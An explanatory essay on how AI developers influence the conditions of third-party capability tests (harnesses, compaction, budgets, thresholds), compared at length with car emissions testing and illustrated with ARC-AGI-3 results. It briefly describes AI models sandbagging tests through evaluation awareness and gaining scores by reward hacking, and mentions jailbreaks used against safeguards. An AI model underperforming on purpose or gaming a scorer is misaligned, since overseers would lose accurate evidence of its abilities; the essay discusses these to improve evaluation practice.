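# When AI developers shape the conditions under which their own models are tested

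## What has to be fixed before an AI model can be tested, and who fixes it

AI evaluation means giving an AI model tasks and scoring the results. Companies quote the scores when they sell a model. Governments and the companies' own safety teams use them to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The developer is the company that built the model, and an assessor is an outside body, public or private, that tests it (many documents write "third-party evaluator"). People want assessors because assessors are independent, but an assessor needs many things from the developer before it can start, and several of them affect the score.

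Until a few years ago, most tests resembled a written exam. The model received a question and returned an answer, which a person or a program marked. In an agentic test, the model works over many steps. If the task is to break into a server, for example, the model receives its instructions as text and replies with a command, such as one that lists the files on a machine. A program outside the model runs the command, adds the result to the record of everything so far, and passes the record back to the model, which replies with another command. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a set limit. A scorer then checks whether the break-in worked.

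The harness is the software around the model in that loop: prompts, tools, memory, retries after a failed command, and the loop itself. Some authors call it a "scaffold". A model can read only a limited number of tokens (the fragments of words in which it processes text) at once, and the record of a long task exceeds that limit. Compaction, a part of the harness that will matter a great deal later, shortens the record so that the model keeps what it needs. Without it, a model at step 200 may have lost the password it found at step 3.

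### Eight conditions

Someone has to settle the matters in the table below before the loop can produce a number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists most of them as elements of any capability test. Time comes from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which treats it as a separate dimension of access because outside assessors often get so little of it. Elicitation, in the fifth row, means drawing out the best performance a model can produce on a task.

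| Condition | The decision | Who usually has most say |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which problems, how many, how hard | Assessor |
| Model version | Which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training), and which safeguards stay on | Developer |
| Harness | Tools, prompts, memory, compaction, retries | Assessor, often on the developer's advice |
| Budget | The tokens, attempts, time and money the model may use | Assessor, sometimes on the developer's credit |
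| Elicitation guidance | The developer's instructions to assessors on how to get strong performance from its model | Developer |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and how several attempts combine into one result | Assessor |
| Access time | How long the assessor has the model, and at what stage of its development | Developer |
| Publication | Which results appear, and after whose review | Both, under contract |

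The last column describes voluntary arrangements, largely as the industry itself reports them. The most specific account is *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it lets outside teams apply their own methods, gives them early checkpoints, sometimes subsidises their usage, and reviews what they publish. Apollo Research, one of those teams, complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently assessors often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

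Each row includes smaller choices. Many models have an adjustable "reasoning effort", which sets how much reasoning they do before answering, and raising it generally raises scores. The firm that hosts a model may also compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can read, so two assessors can test models that have the same name but materially different abilities.

### Why a score is a lower bound

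The score is a function of what went into it:

$$s = f(v, T, h, b, r)$$

Here $v$ is the model version, $T$ the tasks, $h$ the harness with its prompts, $b$ the budget and $r$ the scoring rule. Elicitation guidance and access time are not separate variables because they act through $h$, affecting how many harnesses the assessor can try and how good they are. Publication happens afterwards and determines which values of $s$ anyone else sees.

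An assessor with three weeks might try a dozen harnesses out of the endless number that someone could build. If it keeps the best, then

$$\max_{h\, \in\, \text{tried}} f(v, T, h, b, r) \;\le\; \max_{h\, \in\, \text{possible}} f(v, T, h, b, r)$$

and the right-hand side is what a safety official would like to know. A setup that leaves a gap between the two sides, and so makes the model look less capable than it is, under-elicits. Nobody can calculate the gap. A success proves that the model can do the task, whereas a failure is compatible with a better harness that nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, built their case on this asymmetry, citing an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, that went from exploiting 5% of one set of software flaws to 71% when other researchers changed the harness. Two years later *What Lies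 Beyond Perception* (2026) could describe the point as a commonplace.

The inequality concerns honest successes on the tasks in $T$, and real work may differ from those tasks. A model can also score by reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scorer, or through contamination, where the answers were in its training data or somewhere it could look them up. In both cases the score overstates ability. Choosing the best of a dozen harnesses on the same tasks also inflates the result, because the top score is partly luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from ten governments' testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises assessors to tune their setup on one part of the tasks and report results only from another part that they did not look at while tuning. This second part is typically 20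 to 30% of the items.

Small shortfalls in a setup can add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which nine aspects of a setup each preserve 95% of a model's best performance, leaving 63% overall. At 90% each, only 39% remains. The calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size, because it treats the nine aspects as independent when they are not (a better tool can make up for a worse prompt). The paper's conclusion still holds that a capability claim that omits how the model's performance was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration rather than about the model alone.

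### Which way the developer's interest points

The score a developer wants depends on how it will be used. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models, so the developer wants a high score on it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this incentive with a small economic model. A firm earns a reward $R(s)$ from its score $s$ and bears a cost $\kappa(\ell)$ for the effort $\ell$ it spends influencing the benchmark, so it has reason to increase that effort until a little more would cost more than the extra score brings in. The effort grows when the stakes are higher and when the benchmark is easier to influence. The paper suggests that, in practice, firms may influence benchmarks mostly through the choice of tasks, by affecting which tasks are added and when a task that makes their models look bad is removed.

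The developer's interest reverses when a test checks for a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, says that crossing the threshold usually triggers requirements for protective measures and further risk evaluation. The developer avoids these requirements if the model stays below the threshold. Deciding that a model is below the threshold also treats its test result as the most it can do, when the result is only a lower bound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that performance depends so heavily on the examples and prompts that it is hard to show confidently that a model lacks an ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the stronger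 claim that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

An invented test illustrates the size of the problem. It has 20 hacking tasks, 12 short and 8 long, and a threshold of 50%. The model solves a short task 60% of the time in any harness. It solves a long task 5% of the time in a basic harness, because it loses track of its work, and 40% of the time in a harness with compaction. The second column of scores counts a task as solved if any of three independent attempts succeeds.

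| Expected score | One attempt | Any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 38% | 62% |
| Harness with compaction | 52% | 88% |

The top-left figure is (12 × 0.60 + 8 × 0.05) / 20, and the others are calculated the same way. The model is identical in all four cells, but the developer could skip its extra safeguards under only one of them. Which cell to rely on depends on what an attacker would have, and a serious attacker would presumably have compaction and more than one try. Chance also affects the result. With so few tasks, roughly one run in three of the 52% setup would fall below the line. The Frontier Model Forum sensibly suggests that assessors replicate such narrow misses. But strict replication uses the same prompts and scoring, so an assessor who repeated the basic setup would get about 38% again, which would confirm the developer's arithmetic without testing its choice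 of setup.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions the possibility that a developer could go further and train a model to do badly on tests, and the motive for doing so. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. Researchers mostly worry about models that do it unprompted, which would require evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists mandatory evaluations, reporting requirements and limits on deployment as things a sandbagging model might escape. A developer could escape them more simply, by saying nothing when an assessor leaves out compaction.

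Safeguards are the filters, monitors and other protections that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The assessor tests them by attacking them, often with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to ignore its restrictions. This gives the developer a third interest, because it does best if the attacker is weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports little third-party work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat.

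None of this is evidence that any developer acted on its interests, and those interests can conflict. A high score on a hacking test can trigger safeguards, but it can also impress customers. A developer that underrates its model's abilities may also suffer later if somebody misuses the model.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which the company published on 29 May, is a developer's own statement of how assessors should handle these choices. Its central advice is to settle what a test is supposed to support and then pick the harness accordingly. It distinguishes three claims:

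- **Capability under strong elicitation.** The assessor wants to know whether a model can do something when people try hard to make it. This calls for the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use.
- **Controlled comparison.** The claim is that one model outperforms another under shared conditions. Tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed, and the assessor uses either one common harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. For coding agents OpenAI offers its own open-source harness, Codex CLI, as an example.
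- **Safeguard robustness.** Here the assessor should mount the strongest credible attack for a defined adversary, including any custom harness that such an adversary would build.

A result from one kind of test can be misleading when it is used to support another kind of claim. A common harness is fair for comparing models, but it may lack a feature that a particular model needs, and then the score is weak evidence of that model's limits. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and wants reports to label a result a lower bound if performance was still rising when the budget ran out. On safeguards, the playbook warns that a weak attack hides weaknesses and that an attack with too large a budget exaggerates them. That is fair, but someone still has to decide how large a budget is too large, and the developer would benefit from a low limit.

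OpenAI added two practices of its own, giving assessors specific guidance on maximum elicitation and asking those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. It reasons that people are likely to use the model through that interface and that a stripped-down one would understate its capabilities. In a test for dangerous capabilities, both practices should raise scores, which goes against the developer's interest in staying under a threshold, and OpenAI deserves credit for that. Codex is a more awkward choice for comparisons with other companies' models, because software that one developer maintains alongside its own models may work better with those models than with a rival's. The playbook also calls for extensive disclosure of the claim, the tasks, the system under test, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as reward hacking and contamination,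 but its list does not include who made each choice.

Assessors still have good reasons to want the developer's help. Its staff know the model's quirks, while an outsider who doesn't know that a model depends on compaction may spend most of a short access period finding out. Faulty hosting can degrade a model without anyone noticing, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells assessors to compare early results with published figures, including the developer's own, and to investigate large discrepancies. For an unreleased model, only the developer can supply a version with fewer safeguards, which helps assessors avoid mistaking refusals for inability. Only the developer can supply that model's reasoning traces (records of its intermediate reasoning), where an assessor might spot sandbagging. Most outsiders also cannot run certain experiments themselves.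 To find out how dangerous its openly downloadable gpt-oss model could become after hostile retraining, OpenAI did the retraining itself and had outside experts review the method. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure.

A developer's help with a test is hard to separate from its influence over the result. An assessor that adjusts its setup until it reproduces the developer's published score may have fixed a fault or may have adopted all of the developer's choices, and the score would be the same either way.

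Vehicle emissions testing is a useful comparison because car makers also influenced the conditions of their own tests. *AI Deception* (2023) recounts an extreme abuse, in which Volkswagen programmed engines to lower their emissions only when regulators were testing. Investigators could eventually measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads, so there is a long record of how far the official figures had drifted from real use and which remedies narrowed the gap.

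## How laboratory car tests left the details to the manufacturer

Type approval is official permission to sell a vehicle model, which an authority grants after tests on a few examples. In the European Union, a manufacturer presents a prototype to a national authority, which certifies that it meets more than 70 safety, technical and environmental requirements. The manufacturer can then sell every car of that type in all member states. "Technical services" accredited by the authorities do the testing, either in their own laboratories or on the manufacturer's premises, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

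Manufacturers had considerable influence over who tested their cars. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) pointed out that a carmaker could choose any of 28 national authorities, and that tests often took place in the carmaker's own laboratory, witnessed by a paid technical service. In most member states the manufacturer paid that service directly. The European Commission acknowledged in January 2016 that this could compromise the testers' independence (DieselNet, *EU proposes changes to vehicle type approval framework*). A technical service known for strictness presumably risked losing customers.

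### Twenty gentle minutes

A test cycle is a fixed schedule of speeds that a vehicle follows on rollers in a laboratory. A trained driver watches a display of the required speed and keeps the car within a set tolerance of it. The rollers resist the wheels to simulate the drag of the air and the road, while instruments collect the exhaust. Laboratories test this way because wind, slopes and temperature affect fuel consumption so much that two runs on an open road are hard to compare.

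From 1990 until 2017, Europe used what became the New European Driving Cycle, or NEDC. The driver first repeats a 195-second urban part four times, meant to represent driving in a city such as Paris or Rome, and then drives a faster 400-second part that reaches 120 km/h. The whole cycle takes 1,180 seconds and covers 11 km at an average of 33 km/h, with the car standing still for more than a fifth of the time. DieselNet's *Emission Test Cycles* gives the hardest acceleration as 1.04 metres per second squared, and a car that never exceeded that would need about 27 seconds to reach 100 km/h. Before the test, the car stands for at least six hours at 20 to 30°C.

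The International Council on Clean Transportation, or ICCT (2013), a research organisation, noted that the cycle's designers had not originally meant it to measure fuel consumption or carbon dioxide (CO2). But in 2009 the EU adopted binding CO2 targets with financial penalties, and it used the NEDC figure to judge whether manufacturers met them. Limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides apply to every car, whereas the CO2 limit applies to the average of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year, so lowering the figure for any popular model helped the manufacturer comply. The targets were 130 grams per kilometre (g/km) for 2015 and 95 g/km for 2020-21. Many governments also taxed cars by their official CO2 figure.

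### What a manufacturer could adjust

The Court of Auditors lists the choices that some manufacturers exploited under the NEDC, most of them mundane. They could run in the test car until its moving parts turned freely, and adjust the brakes so that they didn't rub. They could choose a light version, since the NEDC did not account for optional equipment. They could fit tyres with low rolling resistance and little tread, and pump them up hard. They could disconnect the alternator, which otherwise takes power from the engine to charge the battery, or start with a full battery. They could keep the car at close to 30°C before the test so that its oil was warm at the start. The driver could use the tolerance around the required speed to save a little fuel, and the manufacturer could then take 4% off the measured result as an administrative correction.

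A test car could have narrower tyres, inflated to a higher pressure, than the car in the showroom. In *Road load determination of passenger cars*, a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Kadijk and Ligterink (2012) examined a saloon that ran on tyres 235 mm wide at a pressure of 230 kilopascals. Its manufacturer had used 215 mm tyres at 310 kilopascals for type approval.

Hardly any of this broke the rules, and the ICCT said that nothing in its analysis suggested illegality. But *Closing the gap* (2016), from the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism, concluded that manufacturers were increasingly exploiting the flexibilities. An earlier TNO analysis for the Commission attributed at least a third of the officially recorded CO2 reductions, or 9 g/km, to the handling of the test rather than to better cars, according to Zemo Partnership's summary, *TNO report says that CO2 reductions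 are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*.

### Road load

The most valuable choice concerned the rollers. They have to push back against the car by the right amount, and someone must work out that amount beforehand, somewhere else. Engineers call it the road load: the combined force of air, tyres, bearings and dragging brakes on a car at a steady speed on a level road. They describe it with three coefficients:

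$$F = f_0 + f_1 v + f_2 v^2$$

Here $F$ is the force in newtons and $v$ is the speed in km/h. The constant $f_0$ is mainly rolling resistance, which hardly changes with speed. The coefficient $f_1$ covers the part of rolling resistance that does increase with speed, and $f_2$ is mainly air resistance.

The coefficients come from a coast-down test. The driver warms the car up on a test track, accelerates to 130 km/h, puts the gearbox in neutral and lets the car slow down by itself while a recorder logs its speed. Runs in both directions cancel out the wind. In an example from Kadijk and Ligterink, a car of 1,700 kg takes 8.35 seconds to slow from 125 to 115 km/h, a change of 2.78 metres per second. The force at 120 km/h is therefore

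$$F \approx m\,\frac{\Delta v}{\Delta t} = 1700 \times \frac{2.78}{8.35} \approx 566\ \text{N}$$

The same car takes 35 seconds to slow from 25 to 15 km/h, because the resistance on it is only about 133 newtons. A curve fitted through all the speed bands gives $f_0 = 114.2$, $f_1 = 0.386$ and $f_2 = 0.0281$. A technician programs these three numbers into the rollers before the laboratory test begins.

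Under the NEDC, the numbers came from the manufacturer, usually from its own runs on a specialised track. Suppose that it reported $f_0$ as 100 and $f_2$ as 0.0270 for this car. That would match a coast-down lasting half a second longer at the top speed and about four seconds longer at the bottom. The energy that the car needs to overcome the road load is force times distance, added up over the cycle:

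$$E = \sum_i F(v_i)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance that the car covers at speeds near $v_i$. The distances below follow from Kadijk and Ligterink's breakdown of how long the NEDC spends in each speed band. They add up to slightly more than the true 11 km because the bands are coarse.

| Speed (km/h) | Distance near that speed (km) | Force, measured coefficients (N) | Force, low coefficients (N) |
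|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.03 | 133 | 119 |
| 40 | 3.03 | 175 | 159 |
| 60 | 2.48 | 239 | 220 |
| 80 | 2.51 | 325 | 304 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 434 | 409 |
| 120 | 0.83 | 565 | 535 |
| **Energy over the cycle** | | **3,258 kJ** | **3,029 kJ** |

The low coefficients reduce the energy needed to overcome road load by 7%. Kadijk and Ligterink estimate that road load accounts for about 63% of fuel use on the NEDC, with acceleration and idling making up the rest, so the official CO2 figure would fall by about 4.4% if the engine's efficiency stayed constant. Their roller tests suggest that the real effect is about half of that, because engines work more efficiently under a heavier load. For a car at 130 g/km, these two estimates give a saving of between 3 and 6 g/km. The industry was reducing its official figures by about 3% a year at the time, so a careful coast-down could lower a car's figure by about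 as much as the industry achieved in a year.

An observer at the laboratory test would have noticed nothing wrong. The car would have followed the cycle correctly and the instruments would have been accurate, but the rollers would have given too little resistance. An AI assessor who faithfully runs a test in a harness that the developer configured is in a similar position, because care during the run cannot correct an input that was fixed beforehand.

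The differences that Kadijk and Ligterink found were much larger than in the worked example. They repeated the coast-down test on eight cars, most of them from a rental fleet, with normal tyres at the recommended pressures. For two older models, from 2008 and 2009, the realistic road load was 19% above the official one. For six cars that met newer emission standards it was 37% above. One family car had an official $f_0$ of 74 and a measured one of 208. In another case, a hatchback's official road load fell by 6% between the 2009 and 2012 versions, while the power that it needed at 80 km/h on the track rose by 10%. (The 2012 car had wider and less worn tyres, which must explain some of that.)

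They then tested five of the newer cars on the NEDC themselves. With the manufacturers' own coefficients, the cars emitted 11.8% more CO2 than the official figures. Realistic coefficients added another 11.6%. In this small sample, the road load contributed about as much to the gap as all the other adjustments together.

Kadijk and Ligterink also found a loophole in the track rules. A test track could slope by up to 1.5%, and the car had to coast in both directions, but the rules didn't require one direction to be uphill. On a track with a hump in the middle, both runs could go downhill. They calculated that the slope would push a 1,500 kg car forward with a force of 221 newtons, equivalent to about 37 g/km. This must be a theoretical maximum, because a force of that size would make most cars speed up at the slow end of the test instead of coasting to a stop. They give no evidence that anyone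 built such a track.

### Hyundai and Kia

European rules gave manufacturers so much room that they hardly needed to misreport anything. In the United States, the government accused Hyundai and Kia of misreporting, and the companies settled the case on 3 November 2014. Attorney General Eric Holder said they had misrepresented the "road load force" of six models to the Environmental Protection Agency by cherry-picking data and running tests in ways that did not reflect good engineering judgment. The low figures improved the cars' fuel economy on paper and earned the companies more greenhouse gas credits than they deserved.

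The Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia* put the affected fleet at close to 1.2 million vehicles, which would emit about 4.75 million tonnes more greenhouse gas than the companies had certified. The companies paid a $100 million civil penalty. They also gave up credits worth more than $200 million and agreed to spend $50 million on an independent group to certify fuel economy, according to Automotive News' *Hyundai, Kia agree to $350M U.S. settlement over inflated mileage claims* (2014). AFP's *Hyundai, Kia to pay $100 million over fuel economy suit* (2014) quotes a statement in which Hyundai said it had acted transparently and reimbursed its customers. The case never went to trial, so Holder's account of how the errors arose remains an allegation. There is little doubt that the errors occurred, because Hyundai lowered the ratings of about a quarter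 of its cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years by one to two miles per gallon.

That is a correction of about 4 to 7% for a car rated at 28 miles per gallon. TNO was measuring much larger discrepancies in Europe at around the same time, without any suggestion of an offence. How much a manufacturer's choices distort a result evidently does not determine whether they break a rule.

### How far the official figures drifted

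Anyone who keeps fuel receipts can work out a car's real CO2 emissions, because nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2. The ICCT used this fact to build a series of reports. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, the sixth, combined records of about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The largest sources were fuel cards for company cars. Others included Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log every tank of fuel, and the test drives of motoring magazines. For each car they calculated the gap

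$$g = \frac{C_{\text{road}} - C_{\text{official}}}{C_{\text{official}}}$$

where $C$ is CO2 per kilometre. They averaged the private and company cars separately and gave each group equal weight. The gap grew from about 8% for cars of 2001 to 39% for those of 2017.

The next table shows yearly averages for new cars in the EU. Its final percentage is slightly lower because the road figures are based only on the gap from Spritmonitor.de.

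| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
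| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Officially, the average new car improved by 51 g/km in 16 years. On the road it improved by 19.

The size of the gap is less certain than its growth. People who log their fuel use are not typical drivers, although a German survey designed to represent the population gave similar results. A bigger problem is that "real" driving has no single definition. When the Spanish website km77.com reduced the top speed on its test route from 170 to 120 km/h, the gap shrank by 18 percentage points for cars it tested at both speeds. Estimates of the gap in 2017 ranged from 29% to 48% across sources. But all 15 sources showed an upward trend, and a habit like fast driving can explain that only if drivers' habits steadily worsened for 16 years.

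Some of the growth in the gap came from the cars' equipment. Air conditioning became almost universal but stays off in the laboratory, and systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary perform unusually well because the car stands still for so much of the test cycle. Tietge and colleagues cite other studies that attribute more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test, and more than a third to road load. These are separate estimates, so they need not add up to 100%.

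The timing also suggests that manufacturers were responding to incentives. The gap grew faster after 2007-08, when several countries began to tax cars by their CO2 figure and the EU was preparing its binding targets. It tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model and sent the new version for type approval. The gap stopped growing after 2015, when that year's target had been met and the next was some years away. Tietge and colleagues list this among several possible reasons, including a fall in sales of diesel cars, which have larger gaps. They add that manufacturers could conceivably have run out of flexibilities to use. This evidence does not prove motive, but a manufacturer that reported realistic figures was at a disadvantage because its competitors could reach the same target more cheaply.

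These researchers used fuel receipts to measure fuel use independently of the manufacturers' setup. There is no equally simple record of what an AI model can do outside the test.

### When high figures became useful

The EU responded with a new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later.

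| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23.25 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Optional equipment | Ignored | Included |

The European Union (2017) regulation that introduced the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure was intended to give manufacturers less flexibility in testing, and to give independent parties enough technical data to reproduce a result. The Joint Research Centre (2017), the European Commission's research arm, expected official CO2 figures for most cars to be 1.1 to 1.4 times those from the previous test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC).

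The change of test gave manufacturers an incentive to get a low result on the old test, the NEDC, and a high one on the new test, the WLTP, for the same car. The Commission had proposed that manufacturers cut their emissions by 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030, measured as percentages of their WLTP level in 2021, so a higher starting point would make the later targets easier to meet. Until 2020, however, manufacturers still had to meet their existing targets on the NEDC. The starting point also depended on the ratio between a manufacturer's WLTP and NEDC figures. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, from the German research institute Oeko-Institut, had warned about this incentive in October 2017, a month after the WLTP began.

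The Joint Research Centre then compared measured with declared values in 114 sets of WLTP data. The declared values were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and the largest excess was 15%. On the NEDC, manufacturers typically declared about 4% less than the measurement. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, written for the British vehicle rental trade, reported that the researchers also found "some evidence" that manufacturers set up their cars differently for the two tests, raising emissions in one and lowering them in the other. Transport & Environment, which obtained the Commission's paper in July 2018, said the methods included unusual gear changes and drained batteries, which the engine burns extra fuel to recharge. Manufacturers denied any trickery.

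For example, a full battery lowers the CO2 figure and an empty one raises it. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* calculates how much the whole practice might help the manufacturer of a car that would properly measure 100 g/km. The setup raises the figure by 5% and the declaration by 4.5%, to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives 93.5 g/km instead of 85, so the manufacturer would have to make a real improvement of only 6.5%.

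Regulators had worried for years that figures were too low, and the new cycle was supposed to give higher ones, so an inflated result looked like success. Outsiders could not have found the problem in the published data either, because the public databases did not separate measured from declared values, an omission that ICCT's *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* criticizes. The Commission's first remedy was to calculate the starting point from measured values. It also set out to clarify the test conditions and tighten how authorities applied them, and in December 2018 it revised the procedure for converting WLTP results to NEDC values.

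As the loophole closed, manufacturers again benefited from declaring low emissions. The ICCT later found that the gap between official and real-world emissions for German cars was 8% in 2018 and 14% in 2022, as e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports. Inflated declarations may have made the 2018 gap look smaller than it was, which would exaggerate the growth, but manufacturers would have been following their incentives in that case too. Using data from fuel meters inside the cars, the Commission found larger gaps across the EU for cars registered in 2021, at 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

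Manufacturers gamed tests in whichever direction benefited them, and for a while they had reason to push the same car's figures down on one test and up on another. An AI developer can face the same opposing incentives with a single model if it wants a high score on a public benchmark and a low one on a test for a capability threshold. A safeguard against exaggerated scores would then miss scores that were deliberately lowered.

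## The harness: how the software around a model changes its score

The harness plays much the same role in an AI test as road load does in a car test. The best measurements of its effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so the model has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. On each turn it receives, as text, a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions.

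The score depends on how many actions a model takes to finish each level. ARC Prize compares that number with the median among people who completed the level. A model that finishes every level in no more actions than the median scores 100%.

### What the harness does between moves

At each turn, the harness builds a prompt from fixed instructions and the latest state of the game. Around the time it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote the fixed instructions to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. Six other models had already taken the test with the old wording. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* put the cost of retesting them at $40,000, and the foundation decided against it.

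Developers adjust prompts too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, includes results on the programming benchmark FrontierCode. For this benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid creating needless test files. It says the instructions were similar to those in its coding product Codex and were not optimised for the test. Astra finished within half a point of the best Claude model on both versions of the benchmark, and the extra instructions could easily have changed its score by that much.

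The harness has to turn the model's reply into a move. ARC Prize accepts ordinary prose that contains the name of an action, and its software executes the last action mentioned. If a model recommended action 3 and then added that action 1 would be a mistake, the software would execute action 1.

Tools can change the nature of the task. ARC Prize gives models none by default, but it also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and for the guards' patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

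The biggest differences come from memory. Current models reason privately before each reply, and a harness can keep that reasoning or discard it. Suppose a model works out on turn 12 that a switch opens the gate only while the player is carrying a key. The model can use this finding on turn 13 if the harness keeps the reasoning, but if it keeps only the moves and a short comment on each, the model may have to work it out from scratch every turn.

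The record of a long game can exceed the harness's limit, which was 175,000 characters in ARC Prize's harness in July 2026. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit, and some games last for hundreds. A harness can make room by deleting the oldest messages, which is called rolling truncation, or by replacing them with a summary, which is called compaction. Compaction is usually better, but OpenAI acknowledges that each round can drop details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI has given Codex an experimental alternative in which Astra keeps running notes and can search the older text.

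Finally, the harness determines what happens after a failure. According to OpenAI's playbook, a harness that retries failed actions and tracks the model's progress may let it finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. Technical failures can also lower a score. The notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say that if a model does not produce a full set of outputs, the missing tasks count as wrong.

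### Two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The company found this odd because Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its staff looked through the attempts and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted old moves as the record grew. Sol was spending a long time on each move and learning very little.

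OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its own API, the interface through which outside software uses its models, and switched on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One retains the reasoning between turns, and the other compacts the record. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. Sol also produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. It thought less before each action because it had kept its earlier reasoning and no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

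OpenAI ran this comparison itself and wanted a higher score. It also changed the length limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, but says this made little difference because nearly all the text consists of grids, in which one character is about one token. Despite these caveats, the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own later runs support it.

The result was less useful for ranking models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it put Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had 30.2%. But the official leaderboard uses a "semi-private" set of games. ARC Prize doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them through the developers' APIs. Sol had scored 7.8% on them and 13.3% on the public games in the same harness, so the public games seem to have suited it better.

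François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. He told critics that general-purpose settings were fair if they were open to all API users and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He saw "a potential parity issue" when developers used different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as the settings and costs were clear.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses and published all the results. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The scores and costs below are for the semi-private games and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

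| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

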